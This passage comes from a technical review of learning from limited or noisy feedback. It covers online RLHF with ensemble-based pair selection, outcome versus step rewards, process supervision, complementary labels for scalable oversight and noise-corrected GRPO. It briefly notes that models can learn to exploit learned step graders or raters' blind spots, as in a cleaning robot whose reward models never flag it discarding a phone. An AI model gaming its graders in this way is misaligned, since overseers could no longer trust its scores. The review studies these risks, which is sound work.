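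The online version works in batches of 64 prompts. The current model writes sixteen responses to each prompt, and a rater compares two of them. Both the reward model and the language model train after each batch, so raters see the kind of response the model produces now, including any new mistakes.

Earlier online methods often improved for a while and then got sharply worse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this with what they call an affirmative nudge. When the language model trains on response Y beside response Y′, the training signal for Y is

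P(Y over Y′) − ½ + ε,

where P is the reward model's predicted probability that a rater prefers Y, and ε is a small positive number. If P is 0.73, the signals without the nudge are 0.23 for Y and −0.23 for Y′. With an ε of 0.05, chosen here for illustration, they become 0.28 and −0.18. The model is thus pushed towards good responses slightly harder than away from bad ones. The paper shows that this works but offers no theory of why.

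To choose the two responses, the researchers added an ensemble of 100 small networks to the reward model, which increased its size by less than 5%. Sixteen responses form 120 pairs. For each pair, every network predicts the probability that a rater will prefer the first response, and the rater receives the pair on which these predictions vary most. If half the networks predict 0.9 and half predict 0.1, the variance is 0.16. If all of them predict 0.5, the variance is zero, because every network gives the two responses the same chance of being preferred. For a prompt about whether a comment was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

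This method matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000 choices while using fewer than 20,000. Active selection of pairs accounts for only part of this tenfold reduction, which also comes from online training and the nudge.

In the experiment, a larger reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, simulated all the raters and also judged the final results. It made its choices according to the Bradley-Terry formula, which the smaller reward model also assumes, but real raters may not fit that formula as well. Asghari and colleagues also project that a million choices with their method would match the results of a billion offline, a 1,000-fold gain. They got this figure by extending fitted curves far beyond their 200,000 training prompts.

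### Close calls or clear contrasts

Statistical theory favours asking about close calls. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) consider a learner that must work out which response people prefer in every pair of a fixed set. For each pair it estimates the difference in score, with a confidence interval. An estimate of 2 ± 1.5 is imprecise, but the whole interval lies above zero, so the learner already knows the winner. An estimate of 0.2 ± 0.5 is more precise and leaves the winner in doubt. Their simpler algorithm asks about the pair with the largest value of

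margin of error − |estimated difference|,

which is −0.5 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second.

Zhao and Jun's method can need far fewer labels (raters' answers) than a method that always asks about the widest interval. In one of their examples, there are d unrelated pairs, all with a score difference of 1 except for one with a small difference, ε. The widest-interval method needs roughly d/ε² labels, while theirs needs roughly d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and an ε of 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

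They also proved a guarantee for a second, more elaborate algorithm. It is the first in this setting that depends on how hard the particular pairs are, whereas earlier guarantees covered only the worst case. If score differences are bounded, the guarantee's main term is within a constant factor of the fewest labels any reliable method could need. The proof assumes that a fixed set of features explains people's choices, which is a strong assumption for essays or software.

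But close calls can be poor training examples. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 language models respond to each prompt and compared ways of choosing two responses for a judge. They used the resulting data to train reward models and, separately, to train a language model by direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes chosen responses more likely and rejected ones less likely without a separate reward model. The table shows gains in points over the starting model, averaged over four tests for the language model and on one test for the reward model.

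| How the pair was chosen | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Greatest uncertainty | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Large expected gap in quality (DRTS) | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Large expected gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| A large Qwen model against a small one | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Choosing the most uncertain pairs produced a worse language model than choosing pairs at random, and a reward model that was about as good. The two new methods, DRTS and DeltaUCB, pair a response that is probably good with one that is probably bad. Language models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of these comparisons were better than those trained on 60,000 random ones, which is the basis for the claim that one sixth of the labels can be enough. Reward models still needed about 40,000 comparisons.

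The last row complicates that claim, because its method produced the best language model without a judge, by assuming that the larger model's response is better. Much of the benefit for DPO therefore seems to come from the contrast rather than from the judge. The method did badly for reward models and with two other training algorithms. Where a judge was used, it was a language model, as in the Google DeepMind experiment.

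Asghari and colleagues also selected uncertain pairs, but they used the raters' choices to train a reward model, and then trained the language model mostly on the best and worst of the sixteen responses. This may explain why their result seems to contradict that of Melikidze and colleagues. Uncertain pairs may be good for learning what people want, while clear contrasts may be better for changing a model's behaviour.

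Active selection isn't always worth the extra time. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested it in online DPO on models of up to seven billion parameters. The method selected prompts on which the model was unsure what to write, then the pairs of responses with the largest gap in quality by the model's own estimate. It had no consistent advantage over random selection, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. It did protect one fragile model, Gemma-2B, whose general abilities fell by about 10 points on average in some runs with random selection but hardly changed with active selection. The paper tested only one selection method, so its result doesn't rule out that ensembles would do better.

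Prompts differ in value too. "Are you an AI assistant?" produces nearly identical responses, so comparing them provides little information. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, ranked prompts by how much a reward model's preferences varied across pairs of responses. Training on the top 10% of a human-annotated dataset gave better results than training on all of it. However, people had already labelled the whole dataset, so the experiment shows which labels were useful but didn't save any human work.

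### When a model is confidently wrong

All these methods rely on the learner's estimate of its uncertainty, so they don't select an attempt for rating when the learner is wrong but has high confidence.

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in RLVR. The learner can request the correct answers to 20% of its maths training questions and can use the majority vote among its own attempts as a pseudo-label for the rest. Requesting an answer helps only when the majority vote is wrong, and those aren't always the questions where the attempts are most divided. Suppose that on one question five of eight attempts give the correct answer and three give a wrong one, while on another seven give the same wrong answer and one is correct. The first question looks more uncertain, but its majority vote is right, so requesting the answer changes nothing. On the second,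 the vote rewards the seven wrong attempts and penalises the correct one, and requesting the answer reverses this.

Wang and colleagues measure the value of a label by how much it would change the advantages in GRPO. They take the difference between each attempt's advantage under the true answer and under the vote, square these differences, add them up and take the square root. The result is 0 for the first question and 5.66 for the second, the highest possible value for eight attempts. It is also 0 if all eight attempts give the same wrong answer, because a unanimous group gives GRPO no training signal even when someone supplies the correct answer.

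The learner can't calculate this value before it has the answer, so their method, CARE, predicts it. One small classifier estimates whether the majority answer is right, using the model's internal representations, the lengths of its responses and the split of its answers. Questions whose majority answers look reliable keep their pseudo-labels. For the others, a second classifier predicts how much a correct answer would change training. CARE requests answers to the most valuable of these questions and drops the rest. The table gives average scores on six sets of maths problems for three sizes of Qwen3 model.

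| Training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20% of answers, chosen at random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20% of answers, where attempts were most divided | 22.5% | 31.5% | 36.9% |
| 20% of answers, chosen by true value | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| 20% of answers, CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All answers | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Requesting answers to the questions where attempts were most divided was hardly better than choosing questions at random, and for two of the models it was slightly worse. CARE came within about a point of full supervision on the smallest and largest models, and within four points on the middle one. It also beat selection by true value, so its lead doesn't come only from how it chooses questions. The other methods kept every remaining pseudo-label, including the wrong ones, while CARE dropped the doubtful questions.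 When Wang and colleagues used only the requested answers to train models with the other methods, scores rose, but CARE still beat most of them.

CARE reduces the problem of confident errors but doesn't remove it. If the first classifier classifies a wrong majority answer as reliable, that answer goes into training and nobody checks it in that round. Ensembles have a similar problem. The 100 networks in Asghari and colleagues' reward model all take the same internal representation of a response as input and learn from the same choices, so they can make the same errors. Suppose a cleaning robot's reward models have all learned to score an empty floor highly, and none distinguishes throwing away a wrapper from throwing away a phone. Their predictions agree, so the variance is close to zero and the robot never requests a rating for throwing away the phone.

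One safeguard is to choose some attempts regardless of the model's predictions, as Parisi and colleagues' agent does when it visits the places it has tried least. When there are too many situations to count, people can rate a random sample. If a robot throws away a phone on 1% of nights, inspecting 300 randomly chosen nights gives a 95% chance of including at least one when this happens, but at three hours per inspection, this would take 900 hours.

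## What can be learned from totals, group statistics and other indirect labels?

One mark for a whole night's work can still tell a robot what its separate actions are worth, as long as it collects enough marks and its nights differ. Suppose action A is mopping a room and action B is emptying a bin. On one night the robot does A twice and B once, and scores 5. On another it does A once and B twice, and scores 4. If a and b are the values of the two actions, then

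2a + b = 5 and a + 2b = 4,

which gives a = 2 and b = 1. The user never rated either action on its own.

This stops working if the robot always does A and B equally often. One of each scores 3 and two of each score 6, which fits a = 2 and b = 1, but also a = 3 and b = 0, or a = 0 and b = 3. More nights like these would not determine a and b, but one night of only mopping would.

### Rewards from episode totals

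Real marks also vary by chance, so the equations rarely have an exact solution. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, use least squares instead. After each episode k, the agent has a list of counts dₖ, which records how often it took each action in each state, and a total score Vₖ. It estimates the rewards r by minimising

Σₖ (dₖ·r − Vₖ)² + λ‖r‖²,

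where dₖ·r is the total that the rewards predict for episode k, and λ is a small positive number that discourages large rewards. For the first two nights above, this gives values very close to 2 and 1. If the robot always does A and B equally often, the λ term breaks the tie by splitting the credit, and both actions get about 1.5. That estimate predicts every balanced night correctly but undervalues a night of mopping.

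Long episodes make the estimate noisier. If each step earns between 0 and 1, the total over H steps can have a standard deviation of up to √H/2 from chance alone. For 100 steps that is 5, five times the most a single step can earn, so the agent needs many episodes to detect the effect of one action.

It also needs episodes that differ in useful ways. One of Efroni and colleagues' algorithms uses Thompson sampling. Before each episode, the agent draws a reward function at random from those that fit the totals so far, and follows the best policy for it. While the value of mopping is still uncertain, some draws will set it high enough for the robot to spend a night mopping. The agent's regret is the reward it loses while learning, compared with always following the best policy. Over K episodes, this regret grows in proportion to √K, so quadrupling the number of episodes doubles the total regret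 and halves the average per episode.

GRPO uses outcomes more crudely because it never estimates the value of individual steps. Useful steps become more likely over many attempts only because they occur more often in successes than in failures. Efroni and colleagues point out that such methods can use totals directly, but the number of episodes they need can grow exponentially with the episode length H when good behaviour is hard to find by chance.

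All this assumes that the learner can see the states and actions behind the totals. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that if the learner sees only the totals, regret grows exponentially with episode length in the worst case.

Totals can also be preferable when a user could rate every step, because asking for more detail can change the answers. Efroni and colleagues give the example of a company that asks users to score each screen of an app. As the questions pile up, users lose patience and their scores may become more negative.

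### Several marks per episode

A user could also rate an episode in parts. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) divide an episode of H steps into m equal segments and give the agent one piece of feedback for each. With m = 1, the agent gets one rating per episode, and with m = H, it gets one per step. The benefit of extra ratings depends on whether they are numerical scores or just thumbs up or down.

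If each score is the sum of the rewards in its segment, dividing an episode into more segments hardly helps the agent learn. Du and colleagues proved that the best achievable regret doesn't depend on the number of segments, apart from logarithmic factors. More segments give more detail, but the agent has to compare policies by their totals over whole episodes, and adding up the segment scores gives the same total with the same noise. The result assumes that the noise comes from the individual steps, so longer segments have noisier scores. A person's errors may not grow with segment length.

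Thumbs up or down are very different. In the model that Du and colleagues use, a segment with total reward x gets a thumbs up with probability 1 / (1 + e^−x), which is the S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, behind the Bradley-Terry formula. Their bound on regret contains the factor

exp(H·r_max / 2m),

where r_max is the largest reward a step can earn. With H = 20 and r_max = 1, the factor is about 22,000 for one segment, 12 for four segments and 1.6 for twenty.

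This happens because the sigmoid is flat at both ends. A night worth 20 gets a thumbs down about once in 485 million nights, and a night worth 19 about once in 178 million. In practice the user approves of both every time, so the robot can't learn which was better. If the user judges single actions instead, an action worth 1 gets a thumbs up 73% of the time and an action worth 0 gets one 50% of the time. The robot can detect that difference from a few dozen ratings.

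Du and colleagues proved that in the worst case, and with enough episodes, any algorithm's regret must contain nearly the same exponential factor. In their simulations, which had nine states, five actions and 100 steps per episode, regret rose sharply as the number of segments per episode fell from twenty to one. The factor doesn't predict the size of the regret, though. It rises from 3.5 with twenty segments to 72 billion with one, while an agent in those simulations could lose at most 100 per episode.

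Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in problems with too many states to list, where the agent describes each situation by a fixed set of features. They also let the algorithm choose where to cut each episode, and equal segments gave the best guarantee. Cutting twenty steps into 15 and 5 instead of 10 and 10 makes the part of their bound that comes from the sigmoid about nine times as large, because the longer segment reaches further into the sigmoid's flat region. But natural breaks may make the ratings more accurate, which the analysis doesn't account for. Du and colleagues give the example of driving, where a person can judge a turn at an intersection or a parking manoeuvre as a unit.

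A user who rates on a wide scale can therefore wait until morning to rate the night, while one who gives only a thumbs up or down should do so several times a night. Asking whether the night was better or worse than usual may also work, because typical nights then fall near the steep middle of the curve, where the answers are informative.

### Are step ratings worth paying for?

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) shows that learning from n recorded episodes, each with only a total reward, is about as hard as learning with a reward for every step, up to factors that are powers of the episode length H. This challenges the seemingly obvious view that judging every step should teach an agent more than judging only the outcome, since it identifies the mistake. Developers of language models have spent heavily on this step-by-step judging, which is called process supervision.

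Their method is simple. It takes half of the episodes, fits step rewards to the totals by least squares, and fills in the missing rewards in the other half. Any algorithm that requires step rewards can then use the result. For a new policy, the error in its estimated value is at most proportional to

H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R|/δ) / n),

where |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails, and C measures coverage.

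The coverage condition requires that the actions the new policy would take in a given situation also appear reasonably often in the recorded data. To find C, we divide the frequency of each state-action pair at each step under the new policy by its frequency in the data, and take the largest ratio. If the recorded robot looked under the rug at a certain point on 10% of nights and the new policy would do so on 50%, the ratio is 5. If the recorded robot never looked there, the ratio is infinite and nothing is guaranteed.

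This is surprising because the data need not cover whole episodes. Suppose a task has twenty steps with two options at each, the state doesn't depend on earlier choices, and the recorded agent chose at random. Each option appears in half the data, so C is 2, but any particular sequence of twenty choices appears only about once in a million episodes. Researchers had assumed that learning from totals required data covering such sequences, which would make it infeasible for long tasks.

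If the robot passes through the same state between the kitchen and the hall on many nights, the data contain many combinations of kitchen work and hall work. A fitted reward model might overvalue the kitchen work and undervalue the hall work by the same amount, but errors that cancel in one combination show up in another. Jia and colleagues base a proof on this idea, and conclude that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the algorithms rather than from a lack of information in the totals.

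The result also extends to comparisons between two episodes, but the bound then contains the factor e^(2V), where V is the largest possible total. For V = 5, this factor is again about 22,000.

### Where totals fall short

The powers of H that Jia and colleagues leave aside can matter. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) found that an agent learning from recorded data with one label per episode needs on the order of H⁴/ε² episodes in the worst case to get within ε of the best policy. With a reward at every step, the known lower limit is H³/ε². Ignoring constants, a twenty-step task could therefore take twenty times as many episodes with episode labels as with step rewards. However, each episode with step rewards takes H ratings instead of one, so the number of ratings in the worst case is about the same. Episode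 labels then save human time only if a person can judge a whole episode faster than all its steps.

The theorems so far concern goals that are sums, and many goals aren't. For example, a lock with twenty switches might open only when all are in the right position. An agent that is told how many switches are right after each attempt can work out the positions, but if it learns only whether the lock opened, nearly every attempt gives the same result. Ren and Xie prove that for goals that require every step to succeed, a learner may need a number of recorded episodes proportional to 2^H, even when C is no more than 2. For twenty steps, their bound requires at least 262,144 episodes to bring the expected shortfall in the chance of success below one in eight.

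A mathematical proof is like the lock because one wrong step ruins it. Outcome rewards still work for language models because training starts from a model that gets most steps right. If each of twenty steps succeeds 95% of the time, 36% of attempts succeed, so the outcomes are informative. If each step succeeds half the time, only about one attempt in a million succeeds.

When an agent collects its own data, learning from outcomes alone can take exponentially more episodes than learning from step rewards. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, show that it takes only about H times as many if some fixed dataset could cover every policy reasonably well. But they also construct a two-step task, with rewards that depend on d features, where the gap is much larger. About d²/ε² episodes are enough with step rewards, whereas any algorithm that learns from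 outcomes alone needs a number that grows exponentially with d.

Chen and colleagues also warn against fitting a reward model first and then using it to guide exploration, which is a natural way to use totals. The fitted model can steer the agent towards behaviour that never reveals the model's mistakes, and in the worst case no number of episodes is enough. In the mopping example, a robot that wrongly credits everything to the bins might only empty bins from then on. Their algorithm chooses rewards and values together, and favours combinations under which untested behaviour could turn out well.

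The coverage condition is hard to meet for language models because the state is all the text so far, so two answers that differ in their first word never reach the same state again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that covering the states then amounts to covering whole responses. Their proof relies on combining parts of different trajectories that pass through the same state, which is no longer possible here. The theorem is therefore most useful for robots and games, and it doesn't settle the dispute for language models, which prompted it.

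### Step rewards that change the goal

The weakness of process supervision is that someone has to decide what a good step is. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states that an agent that maximises its step rewards also gets the best outcome only if the actions ranked highest by step rewards are always among those ranked highest by outcome.

Adding up plausible step scores can teach an agent to make the wrong choice. Many developers score a step by the chance of eventual success after it, which they estimate by letting the model finish the task from that point several times. Suppose a robot first chooses between two routes. The safe route leads to success 90% of the time, whatever the robot does next. On the other route, one further choice guarantees success and the alternative guarantees failure, and the current policy picks between them at random. If the reward at each step is the chance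 of success, the safe route earns a total of 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. The other route, followed by the right choice, earns 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. The agent therefore learns to take the safe route, although the other one could succeed every time.

Rewarding the change in the chance of success avoids this problem. If the current policy picks its route at random, its chance of success at the start is 0.7. The safe route earns 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 and then nothing. The other route earns 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2 and then 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, for a total of 0.3, so the agent prefers it. This change is called the action's advantage. Jia and colleagues proved that the advantages of any policy are a valid step reward, while rewarding the chances of success themselves can lead the agent to a worse policy.

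Estimating advantages takes many trial completions from each step. A language model can restart from any point in a text, but *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) notes that a robot usually can't return to an earlier state. A trained step grader takes less compute to use, but it can be biased. According to *VeriGate* (2026), outcome checks are reliable when the verifier is trustworthy but don't evaluate individual steps, while learned step graders give finer guidance that a model can learn to exploit.

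### Experiments with step-by-step grading

Experiments on this dispute go back to 2022, when Uesato and colleagues compared outcome supervision with step supervision on mathematical word problems. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) summarises their findings: training on outcomes alone needed few labels but often produced unreliable reasoning, and step supervision greatly reduced the reasoning errors. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues found that graders trained on human ratings of each step were better at checking solutions than graders trained on outcomes. Such ratings are expensive, so later work has mostly looked for substitutes.

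Palandye and colleagues used GRPO to train a model with half a billion parameters on grade-school math problems. The outcome reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. They also tried mixtures of the two rewards. The first column of results covers 1,319 test problems, and the other two cover a sample of 45.

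| Reward | Correct answers | Logically valid reasoning | Deviation from reference length, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 33.1% | 56% | 3.0 |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% | 3.6 |
| 90% outcome, 10% process | 49.3% | – | – |
| Half and half | 57.4% | – | – |
| 10% outcome, 90% process | 61.1% | 60% | 3.5 |
| Process only | 63.7% | 22% | 6.5 |

Step rewards raised accuracy by 10 points over outcome rewards. One likely reason is that they distinguish between failed attempts. Even if all five attempts at a problem end in a wrong answer, an attempt with three correct steps out of four gets more credit than one with a single correct step.

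The paper's figures don't support its abstract's further claim that process rewards gave better reasoning. Only 10 of the 45 solutions were logically valid after training on process rewards alone, compared with 18 after training on outcomes. The model had learned to write long solutions full of calculations that matched the reference but sometimes contradicted each other. Adding a 10% outcome reward raised the number of valid solutions to 27 with little loss of accuracy. These differences need replication because they come from only 45 problems and one small model. The step rewards also came from complete worked solutions, which contain much more information than a final answer.

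*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence for the opposing side. The researchers trained a grader that reads a solution, reasons about it, marks each step as right or wrong and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. The reward depended only on whether that verdict was correct. Since careful checking of the steps tends to lead to correct verdicts, training reinforced the checking too.

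Training on 3,200 solutions labelled only as right or wrong raised a four-billion-parameter model's score from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a grader can find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. In a comparison on a related model of the same size, training on outcome labels gave a score of 77.7, while training on step labels estimated from trial completions gave 61.7. When Fan and colleagues had the grader reason before giving its marks, its score rose by 13.9 points in the first pass through the data, compared with only 0.7 points without reasoning.

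Their theory explains when this should work. It measures information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. The grader's reasoning must contain at least

(uncertainty about the outcome before reasoning) − (uncertainty due to wrong verdicts) − (uncertainty about the outcome that remains when every step's mark is known)

bits of information about the steps. Suppose a solution is equally likely to be right or wrong, which is one bit, and the grader's verdict is wrong 10% of the time, which costs 0.47 bits. If the step marks almost determine the outcome and leave only 0.1 bits open, the reasoning must contain at least 0.43 bits about the steps. If they leave 0.6 bits open, the bound falls below zero and guarantees nothing.

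Mathematics is close to the first case. Agent tasks are closer to the second, because an agent can take only sensible steps and still fail by leaving something out. On a test of finding the first error in agents' work, the same method raised accuracy only from 43.7% to 49.1%. The method can go wrong even in mathematics. One older model got better at judging solutions but worse at marking steps, apparently because it had learned to recognise bad solutions without locating the mistake.

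These experiments don't refute Jia and colleagues' theorem, which concerns what a well-designed algorithm could extract from totals, because GRPO doesn't work out which step earned the reward. Fan and colleagues show that outcome labels can contain a good deal of information about steps, at least where the steps determine the outcome. But for a small model that rarely succeeds, the evidence so far favours collecting step rewards and keeping some weight on the outcome.

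### Statistics about groups

A total describes one episode, but a user may know something even less specific, such as what is true on average over many decisions. Distant supervision can come from such averages or from the combined votes of several unreliable rules.

Generalised expectation criteria are one way to train on an average. The user states what some average should be, and training penalises the model when its predictions over a large set of unlabelled examples have a different average. Amodei and colleagues give the example of telling a language system that sentences contain at least one noun on average. In its simplest form, the quantity to minimise is

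(loss on labelled examples) + w · (stated average − model's average)²,

where w sets how much the statistic counts.

Suppose the cleaning robot has a few labelled objects, and the user adds that about 5% of the things on the floor are worth keeping. If the robot's model would keep only 1%, the penalty pushes it to keep more. But keeping a random 5% would also match the statistic, so the robot has to learn which objects to keep from the labelled examples. More specific statements help more. For example, the user can say in a few seconds that nearly everything with a screen is worth keeping, and this applies to every phone the robot finds.

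In learning from label proportions, the learner has several groups of examples and knows what share of each group has a certain label, but not which members have it. Say the robot sets aside everything it collects in a week, and the user reports what share was worth keeping. In the first week, 10% of the objects were flat and dark, 90% were crumpled, and 6% were worth keeping. In the second week, the mix was 30% and 70%, and 16% were worth keeping. If p and c are the chances that a flat, dark object and a crumpled one are worth keeping, then

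0.1p + 0.9c = 0.06 and 0.3p + 0.7c = 0.16,

so p = 0.51 and c = 0.01. The robot should ask about flat, dark objects and throw away crumpled ones.

This is the same algebra as for episode totals, and it fails in the same way if both weeks have the same mix of objects, because the second equation then adds nothing to the first. It also requires p and c to stay the same from week to week. If the office held a conference in the second week and visitors left more phones behind, the solution would be wrong, and we couldn't detect the error with only two equations for two unknowns. A third week with a different mix would provide a check.

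### Experts who can only rule answers out

Some questions cross several fields, and no single expert can answer them. A cardiologist, for example, may not know what disease a patient has but still be sure that it isn't a heart disease. A label like this, which identifies a wrong answer, is called a complementary label. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses these labels to measure how often an AI system is right when nobody knows the right answers.

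Each question has K possible answers, each in a different expert's field. For every question, the researchers pick one of the K experts at random and ask whether the correct answer lies in that expert's field. A yes gives an ordinary label, while a no rules out one wrong answer. Because the expert is chosen at random, every wrong answer is equally likely to be ruled out.

Suppose there are four options and the system's answer survives 90% of the complementary labels. The system's accuracy isn't 90%, since a wrong answer often survives too. When the system is wrong, the expert rules out its answer only one time in three, because there are three wrong options. Experts ruled out 10% of its answers, so it must be wrong about 30% of the time and right about 70%. In general, if q is the share of answers that survive,

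accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2),

which here is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7.

The estimate is correct on average but noisier than one from ordinary labels, because the formula multiplies any error in q by K − 1. Matching the precision of ordinary labels takes 1 + (K − 2)/accuracy times as many complementary labels, or about 3.9 times as many in this example. The multiple rises steeply when there are many options and the system is weak. In one of Yin and colleagues' tests, a model had to assign Japanese financial reports to one of 16 industries, and it was right only about a fifth of the time. At 20% accuracy, the estimate would need 71 times as many complementary labels as ordinary ones.

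It is best to use both ordinary and complementary labels when both exist. On a set of medical abstracts, ordinary labels alone gave 70.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.96 points, and a weighted combination of the two gave 69.7% with a standard deviation of 0.73 points.

Yin and colleagues also used the estimate as a training signal. A search program proposed different ways of organising calls to a language model and kept those that scored well on complementary labels. On three sets of questions, the resulting systems beat hand-made designs. This is encouraging, but the researchers generated the ruled-out answers from the answer keys instead of asking experts, who would sometimes be wrong or unsure and whose fields overlap. The researchers also tried both the raw survival rate and the corrected accuracy as the score, and reported whichever worked better.

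The formula for accuracy and its margin of error assume that the questions are independent draws from a fixed population. That is reasonable for an exam, but an agent's decisions depend on each other. If the robot spills a bucket at ten o'clock, everything it does for the next hour may go badly. Suppose experts judge 20 decisions on each of five nights, and any two judgements from the same night have a correlation of 0.5. The 100 judgements then provide about as much information as ten independent ones, so a margin of error based on 100 would be far too small. In the theory of segment feedback, Du and colleagues couldn't reuse earlier proofs about whole episodes because the segments of one episode also depend on each other.

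Training adds a second problem, because the robot's policy affects which situations it meets. As the policy changes, so does the mix of decisions, and last month's judgements describe an earlier policy. Judging one random decision from each of 100 nights, and starting again after each large change to the policy, would make the samples close to independent. But the experts would have to look at 100 nights instead of five, and understanding what happened each night may take them longer than judging the decision.

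## How much random error in feedback can training tolerate?

Random errors in feedback tend to cancel out, so an agent can learn from ratings that are often wrong. An error is random here if its probability depends on nothing about the agent's behavior except whether the work was good or bad. This excludes errors that the agent can learn to exploit, such as a user's failure to look under the rug.

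### Combining unreliable raters

Suppose five people each judge whether the office is clean, and each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.84,

where the terms cover the cases in which three, four and five raters are right. With nine raters, the figure is 90%.

Adding raters helps much less when they make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies of verifier errors in *Checking the Checkers* and report that nine leading language-model judges together amount to only about two independent votes. A majority vote between two equally accurate voters, with ties broken by a coin toss, is right no more often than either voter alone.

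A rater can also be a rule in a program. Amodei and colleagues cite DeepDive, a system in which users write rules that each generate many unreliable labels. Snorkel, a later system from the same research group, works similarly. For the cleaning robot, one rule might be to keep anything with a screen, and another to throw away anything crumpled. Each rule labels only the objects it covers, and a model then trains on the combined labels.

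Some rules and raters are more accurate than others, and Snorkel estimates their accuracy from how often they agree, without knowing any right answers. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong. If they are right with probabilities a and b, and their errors are independent, then

2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1).

Three raters give three such equations for three unknown accuracies. Suppose raters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of objects, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The left-hand sides are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. For rater 1, (2a − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so a = 0.9. The same method gives 80% for rater 2 and 70% for rater 3. We have to assume that the raters beat chance, because accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement rates.

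These accuracies determine how much each vote should count. If a rater who is right 90% of the time disagrees with two who are right 70% of the time, and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the single rater has a 62% chance of being right, but a majority vote would side with the other two.

The method fails badly when errors aren't independent. Suppose two rules are copies of each other and right 60% of the time, while a third, independent rule is right 90% of the time. Because the copies always agree, the equations put their accuracy at 100% and the third rule's at 58%.

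### Correcting for known error rates

If we know how often a verifier is wrong, we can also correct its rewards one at a time. The false-positive rate is the share of bad attempts that it rewards, and the false-negative rate is the share of good attempts that it rejects. Define

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate.

A perfect verifier has a J of 1 and a coin toss has a J of 0. If J is negative, the verifier rewards bad work more often than good work.

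Suppose a verifier accepts 30% of bad work and rejects 20% of good work, so J = 0.5. Good work earns 0.8 on average and bad work earns 0.3, so the gap between them is 0.5 instead of 1. The correction is

corrected reward = (observed reward − false-positive rate) / J,

which turns a reward of 1 into 1.4 and a reward of 0 into −0.6. Good work now earns 0.8 × 1.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 1 on average, and bad work earns 0.3 × 1.4 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0. The corrected reward is therefore unbiased, meaning that it equals the true reward on average.

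Correcting the rewards increases their variance. If half the attempts are good, the true rewards have a variance of 0.25 and the corrected ones 0.99, so estimating the agent's success rate with the same precision takes about four times as many ratings. The variance grows as 1/J², so with a J of 0.1 it would take about a hundred times as many.

We can use the same arithmetic to decide how to allocate a limited number of ratings. Raters who are right 70% of the time have a J of 0.4, while the majority vote of five such raters has a J of 0.67. Suppose we have 500 ratings and the robot succeeds about half the time. If we rate 500 nights once each, we can estimate its success rate with a standard error of 5.6 percentage points, compared with 7.4 points if we rate 100 nights five times each. Spreading the ratings out is therefore better when the robot can easily make more attempts. But if it has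 worked only 100 nights, rating each night five times instead of once reduces the standard error from 12.5 points to 7.4.

In GRPO, the correction has no effect on its own. If four attempts earn observed rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the corrected rewards are 1.4, −0.6, −0.6 and −0.6. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of 1.73 and −0.58, the same as for the uncorrected rewards. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) therefore changes the divisor too. It estimates the variance of the true rewards by taking the variance of the corrected rewards and subtracting the part that random errors add. This estimate can fall below zero in a small group, so the paper sets a floor.

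They also tested Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips the division. The table shows accuracy on grade-school maths problems after they flipped rewards at random.

| Model | False positives | False negatives | J | No errors | Errors, uncorrected | Errors, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 74.3% | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30% | 40% | 0.3 | 74.3% | 62.2% | 68.3% |
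| Qwen3-0.6B | 40% | 50% | 0.1 | 74.3% | 48.4% | 56.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 65.7% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
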